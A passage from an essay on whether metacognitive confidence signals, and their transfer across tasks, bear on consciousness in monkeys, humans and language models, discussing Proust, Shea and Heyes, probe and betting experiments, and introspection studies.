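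Proust gives separate reasons for thinking that animals have these feelings. One is that feelings provide a common scale on which an animal can weigh reward against uncertainty. In a task where monkeys saved up tokens and lost them all after a wrong answer, they often cashed in their tokens before answering when they were unsure. This shows that the monkeys combined the two kinds of information, but it doesn't show that they felt the risk, because a simple program could also multiply the number of tokens by the chance of losing them. Proust's other reason is that monkeys and rats have brain structures similar to those that support confidence in people. This reason doesn't carry over to language models.

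On Proust's view, consciousness does not require higher-order thought, so a monkey could consciously feel uncertain without representing itself as being in any mental state. Transfer would then be evidence of flexible monitoring. It would be relevant to consciousness only because Proust thinks feelings make this flexibility possible.

### Applying the argument to language models

Researchers have turned theories of consciousness into lists of indicators for AI systems. These lists generally assume that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and each indicator is meant only to raise the probability that a system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) includes metacognition among its indicators and describes it as higher-order processes that monitor, model and control lower-level ones. Perceptual reality monitoring theory suggests a narrower indicator, metacognitive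 monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. The theory also requires the results to feed into a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions.

A probe that predicts whether a model's trivia answers are right doesn't meet this narrower indicator, because it separates right answers from wrong ones rather than perception from noise, and because the experimenter, not the model, uses the result. Behavioural transfer is more relevant to the requirement about beliefs and actions, since it would at least show that the model uses its confidence across many tasks.

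An accurate report of an internal state can come from a first-order process. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) imagine a rule that makes a model print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations are unusually large. The rule would detect tampering reliably, but it is no more introspective than any other feature detector. For introspection in a strong sense, they require that a model's report depend on internal states that one can't infer from the input, which is close to the requirement for a private cue. They also require that the model represent those states as its own, which accuracy alone can't show.

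Their experiments show how easily a model can seem to meet these conditions. Earlier work had found that some models could detect when researchers had added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials that changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B often reported interference with its activations on these trials too. When it could also choose "the text was manipulated", it distinguished the two kinds of interference little better than chance. The model may have detected only that something was odd, which is still a kind of sensitivity to its own processing, but a much less specific one than the original result suggested.

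Researchers disagree about what their measures of language model confidence show. Cacioli describes answer probability as a measure of fluency and counts it as monitoring only in the sense that it separates right answers from wrong ones, which requires no second-order system. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on declining to answer, two observable measures of confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and they interpret this as a sign of a partly independent second-order signal. But two measures of the same signal would also correlate at only 0.35 if each had a reliability of 0.35.

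Language models may also imitate how people talk about uncertainty, which is a particular problem for Shea and Heyes's method. The method treats flexible metamemory as evidence of consciousness because, in people, it seems to accompany conscious recall. A model trained to reproduce human behaviour could acquire this flexibility through a different mechanism, which might not be linked to consciousness.

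### Four possible results

Suppose researchers train a model to bet on its geography answers, fit a probe to its activations as it answers, and then test the bets and the probe on arithmetic, where each can succeed or fail.

If both succeed, the model has information about its accuracy in a similar form in the two subjects and can act on such information, though it may not be acting on the information that the probe detects. Researchers could test this by removing the probe's direction from the activations and seeing whether the bets become uninformative while the answers stay as accurate. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes a similar test for small artificial agents, in which researchers remove the part that models the agent's own state and check whether confidence suffers but performance doesn't. A positive result would be the best evidence of the four for a general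 signal that the model uses, but the signal could still be a first-order estimate such as "this answer will probably earn a reward". To meet Shea and Heyes's condition, the model would also have to use the signal for something other than betting.

If a probe transferred but the bets did not, this would show that the information exists but give no sign that the model can use it on the new subject. That would count against the kind of availability that matters to Shea and Heyes and to global workspace theorists. It would also weaken the claim that the signal is a representation, since many philosophers hold that a representation must serve some function in the system that contains it. However, the bets might fail to transfer for a more ordinary reason, such as a betting threshold that suits geography but not arithmetic.

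Suppose instead that the bets transfer but the probe fails. The probe may have learned a truth direction that works only for geography, since models seem to have truth directions that range from general to specific. The model could also combine several specialised signals, each of which tracks accuracy on one topic, and bet on their sum. If the researchers had ruled out public cues, such as how obscure a question sounds, this result would be about as informative about consciousness as success on both tests. Shea and Heyes's argument requires the subject to use the signal flexibly, but it doesn't require the signal to have a particular format.

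If a model failed both tests, they would provide no evidence for a general signal. The model could still have higher-order states, because it might represent the state of its knowledge about geography but not about arithmetic.

### Generality without higher-order states, and the reverse

A signal can be completely general and still be first-order. An animal's expectation of food can guide it in visual tasks, memory tests and foraging, but it is still about food. Generality also doesn't make a representation of internal states conscious. A computer program that checks files for damage works equally well on text, pictures and music. In Shea and Heyes's terms, it may represent the computer's own representations, but few people would consider it conscious.

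Higher-order states need not be general. Perceptual reality monitoring theory requires only monitoring of perception, so a creature could meet its requirements without being able to judge its memory. Shea and Heyes require flexibility within memory, across different causes of forgetting and different actions, but not transfer from memory to vision. Singh and colleagues make the same point about language models, treating generalisation as evidence only when it fits what the signal supposedly represents. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, but a representation of one particular state may appropriately be narrow.

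The mixed imaging results and the cases of anterior prefrontal damage suggest that human confidence is partly specific to each domain. If consciousness required a single confidence signal, it would be hard to explain how those patients lost so much of their insight into perception but kept their insight into memory.

Peters and Azimi Asrari offer one reason why confidence could differ between domains even if it is higher-order in all of them. They propose that the brain combines an estimate of how noisy a representation is now with a learned expectation of how noisy such representations usually are. Suppose the current estimate is 3 on some scale for both a sight and a memory, but the person has learned to expect 1 for sights and 5 for memories. If the brain weights estimate and expectation equally, it will arrive at a noise level of 2 for the sight and 4 for the memory, and the person will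 feel surer of what they see. A mistaken expectation about one domain would distort confidence only in that domain. Errors in expected noise could explain why people's confidence doesn't match their accuracy at the edge of the visual field.

Proust's account also implies that a monkey with good self-monitoring could do badly in its first session with a new task, as Brown's monkeys did with brightness, and improve once it has learned what its uncertainty means there. On this account, an animal has to learn its chances of success in each type of task before its feelings can reliably guide what it should attempt.
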